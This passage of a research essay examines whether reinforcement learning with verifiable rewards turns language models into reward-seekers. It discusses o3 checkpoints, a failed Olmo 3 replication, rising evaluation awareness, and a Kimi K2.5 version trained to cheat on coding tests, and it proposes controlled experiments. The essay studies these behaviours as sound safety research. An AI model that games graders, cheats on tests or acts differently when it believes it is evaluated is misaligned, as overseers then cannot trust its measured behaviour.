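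The o3 results don't isolate the effect of breadth, either. The checkpoints came from a single run and differed in how long they had trained, and the researchers did not compare narrower and broader sets of tasks. The results support the claim that more reinforcement learning can make behaviour depend more on beliefs about the grader, but they don't show whether broader training replaces local heuristics with reasoning about the objective.

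The influence of those beliefs may have changed more than how often the model expressed them. On a separate set of tests, the early and late checkpoints mentioned graders in their reasoning about equally often, in 30% to 32% of cases. The comparison is loose because different tests measured influence and frequency. But it fits the learning view, in which an agent may represent something long before that representation controls what it does.

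There is also some evidence that thinking about the grader helps a model earn reward. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers altered the model's internal activity to weaken its representation of the grader. The model then behaved differently and earned less reward in training. A positive skill gap would produce this result, although altering a network can also reduce its performance in other ways.

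Reward-seeking may itself be limited to certain kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and suggest that a model might think about graders while coding but not while chatting. *Puria's Shortform* (2026) argues that models behave differently depending on whether they think a program or a person is judging them, which may keep their habit of satisfying automatic graders literally from spreading to work that people judge. If so, training may have added the rule "when a program is grading, work out what it rewards" without replacing the existing heuristics.

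### A replication that found no effect

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear. This was a project for a training course, while Apollo Research and OpenAI had a large team and access to o3's checkpoints, but the documents, altered models and outputs are public, so others can check it.

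RLVR may not have made Olmo 3 a reward-seeker. The o3 checkpoints came from a run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Olmo 3 had supervised training and then training on preferences between answers before RLVR, so it may have started with less of a tendency to reason about graders. If it also had less reinforcement learning, or gained less from thinking about reward, the tendency might not have had time to grow. Under the equations above, differences like these could easily produce a large effect in one model and none in the other.

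The other possibility is that the test failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable results, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model may only mean that the setup doesn't suit that model. Models sometimes recalled the planted beliefs when asked but didn't use them in a task. Even the version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat showed a gap of only 15 points, so the method can give a weak signal for a model that does exploit its rewards.

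RLVR did make Olmo 3 more likely to mention that someone may be testing it. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model did this over the course of training. The rate was about 1% during initial training, rose with supervised training, fell sharply with preference training and rose again with RLVR. About three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled it. This doesn't contradict the failed replication, because a model can notice a test without caring what the grader wants. But it does make it less likely that Olmo 3 is unaware that it might be evaluated.

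### Varying breadth by itself

A positive control would make the Olmo 3 result easier to interpret. Researchers could train a copy of Olmo 3 to cheat on coding tests, as Redwood Research did with its models, then plant the same beliefs in the cheating and ordinary versions. If a clear grader gap appeared only in the cheating version, the original finding would be good evidence that RLVR had not made Olmo 3 a reward-seeker. If no gap appeared in either version, a flaw in the method would be the more likely explanation.

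Developers could test the effect of breadth by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, with the same total number of attempts. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar experiment on small models, in which researchers control the skill gap and the starting tendency to reason about reward. This experiment would measure transfer directly and check whether a weaker starting tendency is enough when there are more environments. Researchers could then plant opposite beliefs about the grader in copies of each trained model and test the copies on kinds of task that none had seen.

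If broader training replaces local heuristics with reasoning about reward, models trained on more kinds of task should do better on new tasks and show a larger grader gap. If it only adds heuristics, they should do little better on tasks unlike those they trained on, and the gap should stay about the same. If they did much better on new tasks but the gap didn't grow, they would have learned a general skill that doesn't depend on thinking about reward, such as working out what the user wants.

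The experimenters could test the objection about computation by continuing training with a small penalty for longer reasoning. If the objection is right, reward-seeking should fade on familiar tasks, where local heuristics now work just as well, and persist on tasks that keep changing.
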